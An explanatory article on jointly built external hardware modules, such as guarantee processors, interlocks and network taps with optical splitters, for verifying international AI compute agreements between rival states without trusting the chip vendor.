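# Jointly built external governance modules for AI chips as an alternative to trusting the chip vendor

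## Why rivals want a trust anchor outside the AI chip

An external governance module is hardware, separate from an AI chip, that records or restricts how the chip's operator uses it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such modules for agreements between states that do not trust each other, such as a promise not to train AI models above a certain size. Every scheme for checking such a promise has a trust anchor, the component that everyone has to assume works correctly before they can believe anything else the system reports. If the trust anchor is in the chip, everyone depends on the company that designed the chip. An external module is meant to put the trust anchor in hardware that rivals can build, open up and check together.

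Chips are a convenient place to apply rules because they are physical and a handful of companies dominate their supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms copy easily, whereas frontier developers need very large numbers of advanced chips, often more than 100,000. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML and a few others dominate manufacturing equipment. Most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States. This concentration also means that an assurance from the chip usually comes from an American company. A Chinese official has obvious reasons to discount it, and an American official would have the same reasons to discount an assurance from a Chinese chipmaker.

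### What a chip's own signature proves

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU, with the memory and controllers attached to it. It mostly multiplies large matrices. A host computer sends it data and instructions, thousands of arithmetic units work in parallel, and the results go back to the host or across fast links to other accelerators. Small controllers inside the accelerator run firmware, low-level code that starts the chip, manages its power and memory, and determines which outside requests it accepts. The vendor normally writes, signs and updates the firmware, and the chip rejects versions that lack the vendor's signature. Buyers therefore usually cannot replace, or even read, the firmware on the chips they own.

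Vendors already offer a way to remotely check a chip's identity and the software controlling it. This check relies on a vendor attestation, a statement signed with a key that the vendor installed or certified. Details vary between products, but the chain usually has five steps, each of which requires trusting the vendor.

1. During manufacture, a unique private key goes into the chip. Outsiders have to trust that nobody kept a copy and that no other device holds the same key.
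2. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Whoever controls the vendor's root signing key could certify a fake chip, including one that exists only as a software simulation.
3. When the chip powers on, permanent code inside it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware before running it. The vendor wrote this code too. A flaw there, or a deliberate exception, undermines everything that follows.
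4. A party that wants assurance sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns the number together with the hashes and some of its settings, signed with the factory key or with another key that the factory key certifies. The random number rules out an old report. The recipient still has to trust that the key has not leaked and that the reporting code copied the hashes correctly.
5. The recipient traces the signatures back to the vendor's root key and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. The vendor publishes that list.

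A hash identifies a piece of code without revealing what the code does. All five steps succeed even if the approved firmware, or the circuits below it, contain a hostile feature. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Here it includes the chip's circuits, its firmware and the vendor's signing systems, none of which a foreign government can examine in full.

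Trusting the chip vendor is reasonable for a bank that rents accelerators from a cloud company, since the vendor has a reputation to lose and little motive to lie. Rival states have more reason for doubt. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also defeated commercial trusted execution environments, the protected compartments that attestation certifies as intact. A state that runs its own data centres has the same access.

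### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 a public dispute over who can trust a vendor's word centred on the H20, a data-centre GPU much weaker than Nvidia's best. The US government had banned its export to China and then allowed it again. Members of Congress wanted exported chips to report their location. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who had designed chips as a physicist, also planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting. He told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

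On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 chip and to submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal access controls. The statement contained no technical findings of its own. It cited the American proposals for location tracking and claimed that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

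Nvidia denied the charge at once, then published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which mostly argues about policy. The company warned that a hard-wired kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It distinguished such switches from optional software that customers control. Nvidia also stated flatly, "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips." That may well be true, but the statement gave Chinese engineers no way to check it. In the same week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

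Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest guidance reserved for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By January 2026, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, China had in effect blocked H20 sales since about August and was also turning away the stronger H200. The following month, a US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. Fear of backdoors is only one possible explanation. Geopolitechs also describes Chinese scepticism after American officials called the H20 outdated and suggested that selling it would hold back Huawei, and the Chinese agencies involved did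 not answer Reuters' questions. The evidence does not show that distrust of firmware alone closed the market, but the vendor's denial did not reopen it.

Meanwhile, the American side kept giving outsiders reasons to wonder what the chips can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called proposed tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. His account rests on conversations with no written record, and Nvidia did not comment on it. On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI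 computing) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department.

Location software is much less intrusive than a kill switch. Still, a compulsory tool is hard to reconcile with the user consent that Nvidia stressed in 2025, and its output serves one government's auditors. A rival state would be unlikely to accept that output as neutral evidence in a treaty.

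### Prover and verifier

In research on verification, the "prover" operates the accelerators and wants to show that it follows the rules. The "verifier" checks the prover's claims and may also want to steal its secrets. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each state would be the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which each party is a government that colludes with all of its domestic companies and commands the best hackers in the world.

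The verifier fears that the prover will run work without recording it, and that the records it does receive will be false. The prover fears the theft of its model weights, code and training data. It also fears losing control of its own machines, which was the concern behind the H20 summons. Addressing the verifier's fears makes the prover's worse, because a device with access to enough information to detect cheating is also worth corrupting. Even a device that officially sends out almost nothing might leak information through a covert channel, which is a path not intended to carry information, such as the timing of packets.

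A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of data, eases the tension somewhat. The verifier holds the fingerprint while the prover keeps the data private. If the verifier later asks to check the data, the prover has to produce data that match the fingerprint, and altered data will not match.

### When cheating stops paying

It may seem that a verification system between such opponents has to be perfect. Cankaya argues otherwise, using a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is a party willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection. An overt adversary does not mind detection. It can expel the inspectors, cut open the device in plain view and try as many attacks as it likes. A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, and a single failure exposes it. Deterrence works on a covert adversary when

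P × C > G

where P is the probability of detection, C the penalty that follows and G the gain from cheating. At a detection probability of 95%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. At 5%, the penalty has to exceed twenty times the gain.

Treaty partners settle C by politics, and nobody knows G very well. Engineers can work on P, and random sampling is their cheapest tool. Suppose a fraction p of the prover's records hide a violation and the verifier checks n records at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is

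P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of records contain a violation and the verifier checks 3,000 records, the chance that every check misses is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The verifier therefore finds at least one violation about 95% of the time. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a site with billions of records needs no more checks than a site with millions.

Sampling is less effective at catching rare violations. If only one record in a million hides a violation, the same 3,000 checks find one about 0.3% of the time. Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheater has to break often to gain much. Accordingly, Cankaya's goal is that evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. Repeating audits also helps, since monthly audits that each have only a 10% chance of exposing a persistent cheater will do so about 92% of the time over two years.

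The formula assumes that each check detects a violation whenever it examines one, and that the record is complete, since a workload missing from the record cannot be selected for checking. Much of the engineering in external modules goes into making the record complete.

Detection is also less clear-cut in practice than P implies. A fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the parties cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. A cheater who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a smaller effective penalty, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every fault as a breach. Cankaya adds that a covert adversary can rehearse attacks on a replica in secret and use only those that work reliably, so the verifier may see few attempts.

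### From the flexHEG memo to designs without a shared processor

The idea began as a way to prevent violations rather than deter them. In August 2024, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, argued that punishment after the fact might be worthless if a violation led to catastrophe. In the terms above, G or the damage to others could be so large that no realistic penalty outweighs it. The memo therefore proposed an auxiliary processor beside the accelerator that would check computations against rules set by several governments. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through a component called an interlock, so the operator could not bypass the check. Forcing the device open would make the chip unusable. The memo also proposed that governments be able to change the rules without new hardware, and it predicted compelling prototypes by the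 end of 2025.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) released later that month, stated more plainly that the mechanism's political purpose was to substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. Its design would be open source so that each state could audit it. The processor would accept new firmware only if it was signed by a quorum, an agreed number k of the n authorised parties. This is the biggest difference from vendor attestation, where one company's signature is enough.

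The fuller version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), renamed the auxiliary chip the guarantee processor. This small, auditable processor observes an accelerator's use and certifies or enforces agreed rules. Enforcement became optional, so an operator could use the processor only to prove a claim, such as that training a model had taken less than a stated amount of computation, without disclosing the exact figure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were confident that some variant would work but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, also listed protection against tampering by states as an open problem.

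All of these designs need one processor that both sides trust, a requirement the 2026 designs try to remove. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique for verifying a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. The paper instead proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link so that someone can record, hash or check it. Each party relies on its own processors, and passive optical splitters let the prover see exactly what goes to the verifier.

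Cankaya extends this to the later stage of checking. The prover's challenged data would enter an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers that examines it and releases only an agreed verdict. The examination includes replay, which reruns a declared computation to check that it produces the recorded output. The working paper advises the field to give very low priority to building complex chips that two rivals could both trust.

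Without a shared processor, these designs need continuous physical monitoring of the site. They can expose a violation but not block it, because the evidence is examined only after the work has run. They also depend heavily on the prover being a covert adversary, an assumption the 2024 memo avoids relying on.

External modules come in two forms. One is a separate device on the accelerator's data path or the data centre's network. Both sides can inspect this device or check its outputs. The other is an enclosure that several parties seal around the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure is designed so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to detect interference as it happens and respond immediately, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. FlexHEG combines the two forms by placing the guarantee processor and the accelerator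 in the same sealed enclosure.

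## A checking processor on the accelerator's data path

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed description of the flexHEG design. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that pass through the interlock, and an enclosure around all of this hardware stops anyone from running a wire around the interlock unnoticed.

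A sensor beside the accelerator, such as a power meter, can only monitor activity. An interlock can also hold data back, and the operator can send data to the accelerator only through it. Inspectors can concentrate on the guarantee processor and treat the accelerator as a black box. IFP, an American think tank, says the interlock allows verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack". This is true of data crossing the accelerator's boundary but less clearly true of what the accelerator does with the data inside, a problem that much of the design tries to address.

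### One training job, from data to certificate

Suppose a treaty forbids using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train a model. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total used in training roughly indicates how capable the model will be. A developer wants to prove that it stayed within the limit without revealing its new model's size, data or methods.

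The job starts with a power cycle, which clears the accelerators' memory so that earlier work cannot carry over into the new run. The code, the training data and the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then enter through the interlock, which records the size and hash of any data from outside the cluster.

During the run, the host computer sends the accelerator a stream of kernels, small programs that carry out steps such as multiplying two matrices. As each step happens, the developer's software declares to the guarantee processor which blocks of memory went in, which operation ran and where the result is. These declarations form a compute graph, a record of every step that led to each piece of data. Petrie and Aarne also consider having developers declare the whole computation in advance, which works for models that perform the same steps on every input but not for mixture-of-experts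 models, which choose the parts of the network to use as they go.

A declaration might be false, so the guarantee processor recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results and compares them with what the accelerator produced. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total. If it rechecks one result in 192, a developer who falsifies a single result will probably go undetected. One who falsifies 1,000 results has a (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%, chance of going undetected, provided nobody can predict which results the processor will pick.

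Recomputation tests whether the declared work is real, but it cannot rule out undeclared work. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the operator produces records for all its workloads and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. A large shortfall would suggest hidden work.

At the end, the guarantee processors sign "receipts" for what they observed. One receipt might record that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a set of weights. The processors can merge this into a receipt for the total, and then into a certificate showing only that producing the weights took fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer gives the verifier this certificate and keeps the receipts private. The method requires a claim precise enough for a machine to check, such as a limit on operations. For vaguer claims, such as that a model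 is "safe", a human inspector might have to read the detailed receipts under supervision.

Petrie and Aarne regard automated checking of the compute graph as the most valuable research goal, but acknowledge that it needs a lot of work. There are simpler methods. An operator could save snapshots of memory and explain them to auditors later, but this would expose trade secrets. A software classifier could also guess the type of workload from power use and traffic patterns, but an operator with access to the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed.

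### Forming an encrypted cluster

Large training runs use thousands of accelerators, and each one on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To support claims about the whole run, the guarantee processors have to control which devices exchange data, which they do with encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. This method is slow, so the devices use it only to share session keys, which encrypt most of the data much faster. The protocol has seven steps.

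1. The operator declares a map of the cluster that lists, by device ID, which devices may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map to find the devices it will send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table stored on the device or from an outside governance system. The governance system first has to approve the connections, and it can add limits on time or bandwidth.
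4. The processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware for outgoing data.
5. It locks a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient unlocks its copy and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into its hardware for incoming data, and the job can begin.

A device that is not on the map receives only scrambled data, so the map limits how many accelerators can work together. Step 3 also determines how much outsiders learn. If every cluster needs approval, the authorities see each configuration before the job starts and can reject it. With a stored table, outsiders learn nothing, but rivals need to agree on which keys belong to genuine devices, which the vendor decides in ordinary vendor attestation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the devices'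 manufacture publish its own table, so anyone can compare the tables.

The protocol gives each sender one session key for all its recipients, because training often involves sending the same data to many devices. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore gets the keys of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge their traffic. Senders could expose forgeries by occasionally signing a hash of their recent messages with their private keys. Some network switches add up data from several accelerators in transit. Those switches would need their own guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data before adding it.

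### Counting operations across many accelerators

A full compute graph is too large for every device to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators, each running 10 kernels per second at 1 kilobyte per kernel, would add a gigabyte every second. Enforcing a limit on total operations requires much less information.

Each interlock keeps a log with one entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. Write L_i(s) for the number of operations that interlock i has recorded for accelerator s. As accelerator i works, L_i(i) rises. Every message it sends to another accelerator starts with a copy of its whole log. When a message from j reaches i, interlock i updates each entry to the higher of the two values:

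L_i(s) ← max(L_i(s), L_j(s))

The sum of all entries in L_i is then the number of operations that could have contributed to the data at i.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. A's log then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

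Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this minor compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log would still slow down short messages, since 30 megabytes take 0.3 milliseconds to send at 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators, and very large clusters would probably need this.

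An accelerator could send its log, keep computing while the rest of the message streams out, and put the results of that unlogged work at the end. To prevent this, the log includes an allowance for operations during transmission, and the interlock stops the stream if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. The resulting error does not accumulate across messages, because recipients take the maximum of the counts rather than their sum.

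A developer could also try to hide operations from the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster with its counters at zero and loading the model as "training data". Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor can inspect outside data, for example to confirm that humans wrote it, and sign its hash. Alternatively, the interlock can accept only data whose hash was recorded long enough ago, perhaps on a public blockchain. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its output had to wait three months before re-entering, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and nine waits, or at least 27 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could still enter freely, as long as the interlock logs them to prevent them from accumulating unnoticed.

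The method misses some work. An accelerator might spend days generating practice answers for a model and send nothing because none were worth keeping, so its operations would never appear in the other logs.

It also needs a correct count from each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the accelerator's built-in performance counters, from the kernels or from power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates existing performance counters as the weakest approach against someone determined to cheat, because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

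### Where the device could sit

Data can enter a server by several routes. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink, a very fast connection within the rack. Network cards connect the rack to other racks. A separate "frontend" network connects it to storage and the internet, and another network carries management traffic. How many of these routes a guarantee processor covers depends on where it is placed.

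| Place | What it sees | What it can block | What an attacker could fake or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement network card | Traffic between servers or racks, plus accelerator memory through direct reads | Data moving through the card | Memory reads, and any traffic on other routes |
| Added PCIe device | Accelerator memory through direct reads | Nothing by itself | Memory reads |
| Server management module | Power use and the state of the board, possibly accelerator memory | At most, the server's power | Most readings, since data does not flow through it |
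| Chiplet at the memory | All traffic to and from memory | Access to memory, if its designers include that function | Work that stays inside the accelerator's main chip |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. It sits between the server and the network, often has its own processor and encryption hardware, and is replaceable. Amazon fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems, and its Nitro cards already serve as a security boundary between customers who share a machine. However, large cloud companies have built their own network management around such cards, so replacing them would be costly.

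The network card also cannot check NVLink traffic or instructions from a host processor in the same server, because neither passes through it. For the card to be a true interlock, the enclosure would have to contain everything behind the card, which in an NVL72 could mean the entire rack. The frontend and management networks would need interlocks as well.

A device in a spare PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-in cards, would be easier to install. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read accelerator memory without going through the host processor. But the data pass through several components on the way, and a sophisticated attacker could substitute false readings. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data from the machine's owner, also blocks such reads in the version that Petrie and Aarne examined.

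The management module, which monitors and controls the server, is perhaps the simplest part to swap. An industry standard called DC-SCM makes it a plug-in card, and the NVL72 mostly follows that standard. The accelerator's data don't pass through the module, so changing it hardly affects performance, but this also makes it a poor interlock.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) offers a much closer view of the computation. These stacked memory chips sit next to the accelerator's main chip and hold the weights and intermediate results. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small separate piece of silicon, beneath the stacks to give trustworthy results even if the main chip misreports its work. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots and recheck random samples of the declared work. An attacker would struggle to reach it without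 damaging the memory, and because leading accelerators share the HBM standard, one design could serve several vendors.

Placing the chiplet beside the memory instead would also put it on this path, but space there is tight and any delay slows the accelerator. Neither version can be added to existing chips, and both need help from memory or accelerator manufacturers. The industry's direction may help. Memory makers have been working on adding processors to HBM, and *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) examines dividing the memory controller between the main chip and the bottom layer of the stack.

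A checking processor could observe the most from inside the main chip. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, some with access to everything on the chip. But using them would require Nvidia's firmware and signature, so the check would again depend on trusting the vendor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that a separate guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. If the processor breaks, a working accelerator sits idle, and if an attacker takes control of the processor, every certificate it signs is worthless.

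### How much encryption costs

Each location also implies a different amount of data to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, using the common encryption method AES-GCM. It applies about 14 rounds of four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Detecting altered messages adds half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the share of its computing power needed is

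(bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15)

This gives about 3% for NVLink, 11% for memory and 0.5% for PCIe, the route to the wider network. The paper's PCIe line misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 GB/s, which is the memory figure, but the 0.5% result is correct for the actual 128 GB/s.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the specifications of Rubin, which Nvidia launched in January 2026. Rubin's NVLink is four times as fast as the H100's, and its memory is about seven times as fast. The H100 handles 8-bit floating-point (FP8) and 8-bit integer (INT8) arithmetic at the same rate, but on Rubin Nvidia raised the FP8 rate to 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second and cut the INT8 rate to 0.25 × 10^15. For the network route, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* gives 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, per second for each accelerator.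 Repeating the calculation with these figures gives very different answers for FP8 and INT8.

| Route | H100 traffic | Share of H100 | Rubin traffic | Share of Rubin, FP8 rate | Share of Rubin, INT8 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3.6 TB/s | 1.5% | 108% |
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 11% | 22 TB/s | 9% | 660% |
| Wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 200 GB/s | 0.09% | 6% |

Encryption uses integer operations, so on this estimate Rubin could not encrypt its NVLink traffic even if its integer units did nothing else. A sensible design would use dedicated circuits instead, so this shortfall does not make encryption impractical. The FP8 column better indicates how large those circuits would be relative to the whole chip, and by that measure the burden of encryption has fallen slightly.

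The absolute speed required has still risen sharply. The fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypt 100 gigabytes per second. Matching the H100's NVLink would take nine times that capacity, Rubin's NVLink 36 times and Rubin's memory 220 times. Delay is less of a problem, because AES-GCM can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrive. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches the Rubin AI Platform*, Rubin's built-in confidential computing covers the host processor, the accelerator and NVLink. But rivals would still have to trust Nvidia's hardware to handle the keys.

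If an interlock cannot encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample. Two devices share a secret random seed that determines which blocks of data get a genuine signature. The rest get a meaningless one that looks the same. The recipient checks only some of the genuine signatures, so an attacker cannot tell which blocks can be altered without detection. This takes far less computation than full encryption, but it does not keep the data secret and might miss a few altered blocks.

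### Keeping pace with new accelerators

The design's main weakness is that an interlock has to keep pace with each new generation of accelerators. A power meter can stay in use for years, but an interlock that is slower than the links it guards slows the whole cluster, and operators would press to remove it.

Nvidia (2026) described Rubin as six chips designed together, including the accelerator, the NVLink switch and the network card, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to the company's "annual cadence" of new generations. An outside team would need details of each new design well before its release, and the vendor might not want to share them. Every party to the treaty would also have to audit each new interlock. If the audits took more than a year, the audited version could already be a generation behind.

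The device's location affects how quickly it becomes outdated. PCIe devices and management modules use common standards and do not have to handle the accelerator's full traffic, but they are the easiest to deceive. A chiplet at the memory is much harder to deceive, but it has to handle the fastest traffic.

Petrie and Aarne try to ease this by separating the slow guarantee processor from the fast components that move the data. The processor would read from a buffer, a small temporary store on the data path, and control the encryption hardware. Manufacturers could then upgrade the fast components and keep most of the audited processor. Inspectors would still have to check the buffer and encryption hardware, because both would remain part of the trusted computing base.

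The long lead times of AI hardware are one reason why Cankaya prefers network taps, which inspectors could add to existing data centres.

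## Hashing devices on a data centre's network links

A network tap records the traffic on the cables around the accelerators without modifying the accelerators themselves. This works because a secret workload is of little use to the prover until its results leave the data centre. If the verifier holds hashes of all outgoing traffic, it can ask the prover to account for any part of that traffic, and results from undeclared work will not match any declared job.

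Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) introduced the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary whose devices commit to the traffic crossing it. A perimeter can enclose just part of a data centre. For inference (running a finished model to answer requests), Cankaya suggests perimeters of a few hundred accelerators each. A training run spreads across many such groups, so it needs either one perimeter around the whole cluster or extra taps inside it.

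The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It sits on the "north-south" links that connect a data centre to the outside world. Links between machines inside the building are called "east-west". The paper focuses on clusters that serve language models to outside customers.

### From a customer's request to a stored hash

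When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the encrypted request crosses the internet to a gateway in the data centre, which decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits just behind this gateway, so it receives readable data. The request passes through the device to the accelerators, and the answer returns by the same route. In the paper's worst case, each token of the answer (a word or part of a word) travels in its own packet.

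Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. The device then hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the session keys so that the evaluation environment can decrypt the data later. However, Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that some trusted execution environments hide the keys even from the machine's owner, so the prover cannot supply them. Nvidia is moving towards this kind of encryption, so a treaty might have to restrict a security feature that customers value.

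Each packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields can hold almost any value. The prover's software could use these fields to send messages. For example, it could use the port number, which identifies one end of a connection. If port 5000 means 0 and port 5001 means 1, each connection transmits one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. When the data centre opens the connection, it can choose from about 28,000 ports, which gives nearly 15 bits per connection.

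The device removes these messages with an active warden, a component that intercepts each packet and overwrites its free fields before forwarding it. It fills unused space with zeros and replaces port numbers with random ones, keeping a table of the originals so that it can direct replies correctly. It also shifts the sequence numbers, which keep packets in order, by a random amount that is fixed for each connection.

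Packet timing and small variations in the light that transmits the packets can also carry messages. The warden therefore holds packets in a buffer and sends them on a fixed schedule. A 10-millisecond buffer would be tolerable for a chatbot, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

A separate processor hashes the packet contents, without the headers, in groups of an agreed size. Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a dedicated fibre. Each party records when each hash arrives. The device does not add its own timestamp, because the last digits of a very precise time could hide a message.

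### Random numbers that neither party controls

The warden needs a steady supply of random numbers for the free fields. A fixed formula would be easier to check, but outsiders could then predict the sequence numbers and hijack connections. If one party supplied the numbers, it could choose them to encode its own messages.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol:

1. The prover and the verifier each use their own device to pick a secret number and send the other a commitment to it.
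2. Once both have sent commitments, they reveal the numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. The prover had to fix its number before learning the verifier's, so it could not control the result, and neither could the verifier. The result is random as long as one party picks randomly, even if the other always picks zeros. A party that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious.

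The parties prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. The warden has to use them in order, which prevents anyone from saving a convenient number for later.

### How glass splitters replace a shared processor

In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes the taps as a critical point of failure for both parties. A corrupted tap could let the prover's secret results through or pass the prover's data to the verifier.

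To guard against both, the parties check each other's processors through passive optical splitters. A simple splitter is two fused strands of glass fibre. Part of the light crosses from one strand to the other, producing a second copy of the signal. The splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors have far less to examine than in a chip. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the party receiving the copy from interfering with the original link.

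| Component | Possible abuse | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number generators | Choosing values that carry a message | Both parties commit to their numbers before seeing the other's |
| Active warden | Writing its own values into headers | Both parties compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Hash processor, on which the verifier relies | Sending the prover's data to the verifier | The prover receives a copy of the output and recomputes the hashes |
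| Re-timer on the hash link, which the prover controls | Changing or dropping hashes | The verifier's hash processor compares the re-timer's output with what it sent |

The hash processor poses the greatest risk to the prover because it handles customers' conversations in readable form and the verifier may have built it. But the prover has its own record of the same traffic, so it can calculate what every hash should be and compare them with its copy of the processor's output. The re-timer protects the prover's secrets on this link by removing any signals hidden in the timing or the light.

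Each party still needs some processors that it trusts, which is easier than agreeing on a shared chip but still difficult. Even the receiver that turns light into bits contains a sophisticated signal processor, and Cankaya warns that securing the supply of such parts for a single country takes years and expensive infrastructure.

If the verifier's hash processor detects a forged hash, it needs a way to raise the alarm from inside the prover's building. The prover must not be able to block this alarm channel, and the verifier must not be able to use it to extract secrets. The design does not solve this problem, and Cankaya lists it among the open research questions.

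### Challenging a random sample

The verifier checks the prover's declarations by challenging some of the hashes. For each chosen hash, the prover sends the requests and answers it covers to the evaluation environment. The environment replays the declared computation, rebuilds the packets, hashes them and compares the result with the original hash. If the prover had disguised the results of secret work as an answer to a customer, the stored data would match the hash, but replaying the customer's request would produce a different answer.

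The prover needs a careful index to respond to challenges. If each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. Hashing more packets together saves storage but makes each challenge more laborious. A single hash could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would mean replaying the whole month.

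Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence (1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 0.96). The paper's example cluster of 100,000 accelerators produces 200 million tokens per second, so with one hash per token, 3,200 hashes cover only 16 microseconds of its output.

However, 0.1% of such a large cluster's output is 200,000 tokens per second, or about 17 billion a day, and a prover could do a lot of hidden work with that. To detect misreporting in 0.01% of records with the same confidence, the verifier would need about 32,000 challenges, still a tiny share of the traffic. The parties would have to decide how much hidden work they can tolerate before choosing the sample size.

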